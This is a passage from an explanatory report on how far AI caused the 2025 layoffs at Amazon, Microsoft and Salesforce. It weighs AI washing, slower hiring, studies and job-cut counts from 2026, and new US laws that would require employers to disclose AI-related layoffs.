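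Peter Cappelli, the Wharton professor who noticed that employers tend to describe what they expect AI to do, also recalled that share prices used to rise when companies announced layoffs. Some companies therefore announced "phantom layoffs" that never took place, until investors noticed and stopped rewarding them. Cappelli's point about expectations closely fits Jassy's June 2025 forecast, but not Marc Benioff's claim that AI was already handling half of Salesforce's customer conversations. The objection to Benioff's claim is that his figures don't support its size.

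It is also doubtful that mentioning AI raises a company's share price. Andy Challenger thought in February 2026 that the market was rewarding companies that mentioned it. The Financial Times, in the August article that The Irish Times republished, checked a year of announcements and found that the share price rose the next day after fewer than half of them. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies. Many of them were software makers whose shares investors were already selling because of AI, so the announcements may not have caused the decline. Executives could still have wrongly expected investors to reward them. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford University, believes many of the announcements were attempts to "impress" investors.

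Of the three companies, only Salesforce can seriously be accused of AI washing, or exaggerating AI's role in its job cuts. Microsoft didn't mention AI in its announcements, and Jassy denied that it was driving Amazon's cuts. The link between AI and the cuts at these two companies came mostly from journalists and analysts, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas appears to have accepted it when classifying the cuts.

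The research company Forrester defines AI washing more broadly. According to Zillman, its definition also includes layoffs that companies make too early, hoping for AI savings that haven't arrived. Amazon's October cuts could fit that definition if Jassy's forecast influenced the decision, but nobody outside the company can establish whether it did.

### How AI's role could be larger than it looks

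Companies can also understate AI's role. At the time of Amazon's October cuts, senators were asking the company about automation and foreign workers, and some of its employees were organising against its AI plans. Saying that software had replaced people would have made both problems worse. Microsoft sells AI tools to office workers and their managers, who may not want to hear that the tools led to layoffs.

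A larger gap in the evidence is that AI can shrink a workforce without layoffs. Suppose 10% of the people in a 1,000-person department leave each year, and the company stops replacing them because AI handles the extra work. The department has 900 people after one year and 729 after three. Challenger, Gray & Christmas records no cut because the company has announced none, and the company has no mass layoff to report in a WARN notice.

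Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, thinks slower hiring is a more important effect of AI than layoffs. She told the Financial Times that AI was contributing to the decline in hiring, because people could do a little more with less and companies "have got away with not hiring at the usual rate". She did not find the big layoff announcements very credible. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab has found steep falls in hiring for entry-level jobs that are highly exposed to AI.

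By contrast, the Yale Budget Lab later found little difference in hiring, job growth or pay between occupations exposed to AI and others. Layoffs in the US information sector, which includes technology and media companies, had been rising since December 2025, but the lab couldn't link this directly to AI. Its results are compatible with the earlier finding if AI mostly harms young applicants, since a fall in entry-level hiring may not show up in an average for a whole occupation.

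Salesforce is the clearest case of this among the three, because it stopped replacing support engineers who left. Microsoft and Amazon don't publish how many departing employees they chose not to replace. If AI mainly affected hiring at these companies in 2025, little of its effect would appear in the layoffs.

### Company-level studies from 2026

In a February 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their companies' headcount by only 0.7% over the next three years.

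At that rate, over three years Amazon would lose about 2,450 of its 350,000 office jobs and Microsoft about 1,600 of its 228,000 jobs. Amazon cut nearly six times as many in October 2025 alone, and Microsoft cut more than nine times as many during the year. Either the two companies expected far more from AI than a typical employer, which is possible because they develop and sell it, or they had other reasons for most of the cuts.

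Another 2026 paper found that the companies using AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it. This fits poorly with the view that adopting AI normally leads to layoffs, but it doesn't prove that AI creates jobs. A company that is growing fast has more money for new software and would have hired more people anyway.

Some research fits the AI explanation more closely. 中财网 summarised studies in which large companies laid off a relatively high share of staff after adopting AI, with early-career employees affected more. Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce are all large, but none of these results is specific to them, and an average for large companies can't show why one of them made a particular cut.

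### The rise in AI-attributed cuts in 2026

Employers blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts in the first seven months of 2026, about 24% of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director. That was already twice the number for the whole of 2025.

The count of job cuts attributed to AI then rose by only 9,000 or less from August to October. In November it rose by 20,992, more than 16 times October's increase, 中财网 reported. That brought the year's total to 142,393 and the total since 2023 to 214,218. Market and economic conditions were the leading reason for cuts in November, accounting for a third of them, while AI accounted for 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

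The employers citing AI also changed. Andy Challenger said that they now included consumer products makers and insurers, "not just technology companies". AI may be affecting more kinds of work, or a single large plan may be distorting the figures again. Procter & Gamble's plan to use automation to shrink its supply workforce by 2030 probably accounts for most of November's 16,807 cuts in consumer products. If Challenger's firm attributed all of those cuts to AI, they made up 80% of the month's AI total.

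None of this shows what caused the 2025 cuts. Employers' willingness to mention AI has changed, and the firm may also have changed which cuts it attributes to AI. Its April 2026 report suggests that it now includes cuts made to pay for AI. If so, it could count as an AI cut one that it would once have listed under "Cost-Cutting".

The much stronger models of 2026 don't settle whether AI explains the 2025 cuts either. When Microsoft chose which engineers to dismiss in May 2025, it could only replace them with the tools available then. Later models can't explain those dismissals, even if they would have led Microsoft to cut the same jobs.

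AI has improved quickly, which makes it more reasonable to think that executives cut jobs in 2025 because they expected that improvement. But they could have been right about AI and still made the cuts for other reasons. Only evidence from inside the companies, such as the planning documents for the cuts, could show how much their expectations about AI mattered.

### Laws that would require disclosure

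Several states and members of Congress want employers to report AI-related layoffs directly. New York asks about them on a form. California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to include information about AI in the notices they already give before mass layoffs, relocations or closures. The law applies when AI or other automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes job losses by replacing or automating jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

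The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a summary every quarter. The law doesn't change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or which layoffs require notice, as the law firm Littler explained in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of the cost of complying and the possible penalties.

California's wording covers replacement but would exclude much of what Amazon and Microsoft described. A company that removes managers to move faster in an AI market, or saves on salaries while it builds data centres, has not automated the jobs it cuts. Salesforce, which is based in San Francisco, is the most likely of the three to have something to report. But most of its support cuts never appeared in a WARN notice, and the new law wouldn't have changed that.

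Under a similar rule in force since October 2026, Connecticut uses WARN notices to find out whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology. Washington state, where Amazon and Microsoft are based, is not one of the three states Giella lists.

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the results, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025). The draft covered public companies, which would have 30 days after each quarter to disclose how many employees they had laid off "largely due to AI", CIO Dive reported. Three members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026, and neither bill had become law by early December.

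Under that wording, Amazon and Microsoft could have reported zero job cuts caused by AI for 2025, since executives at both had denied that AI was the main cause. The company decides what counts as "largely", so outsiders would still need to know how it made that judgement.

New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require more detailed reporting. The bill was awaiting Hochul's signature in late August 2026, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). It would apply to listed companies, and to businesses with more than 50 employees, that do business in the state. Each year they would have to report the number of employees displaced because of AI, the hours of work lost and gained, the new jobs created, and the positions eliminated by choosing not to refill them. Salesforce has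 never published that last figure for its support department.
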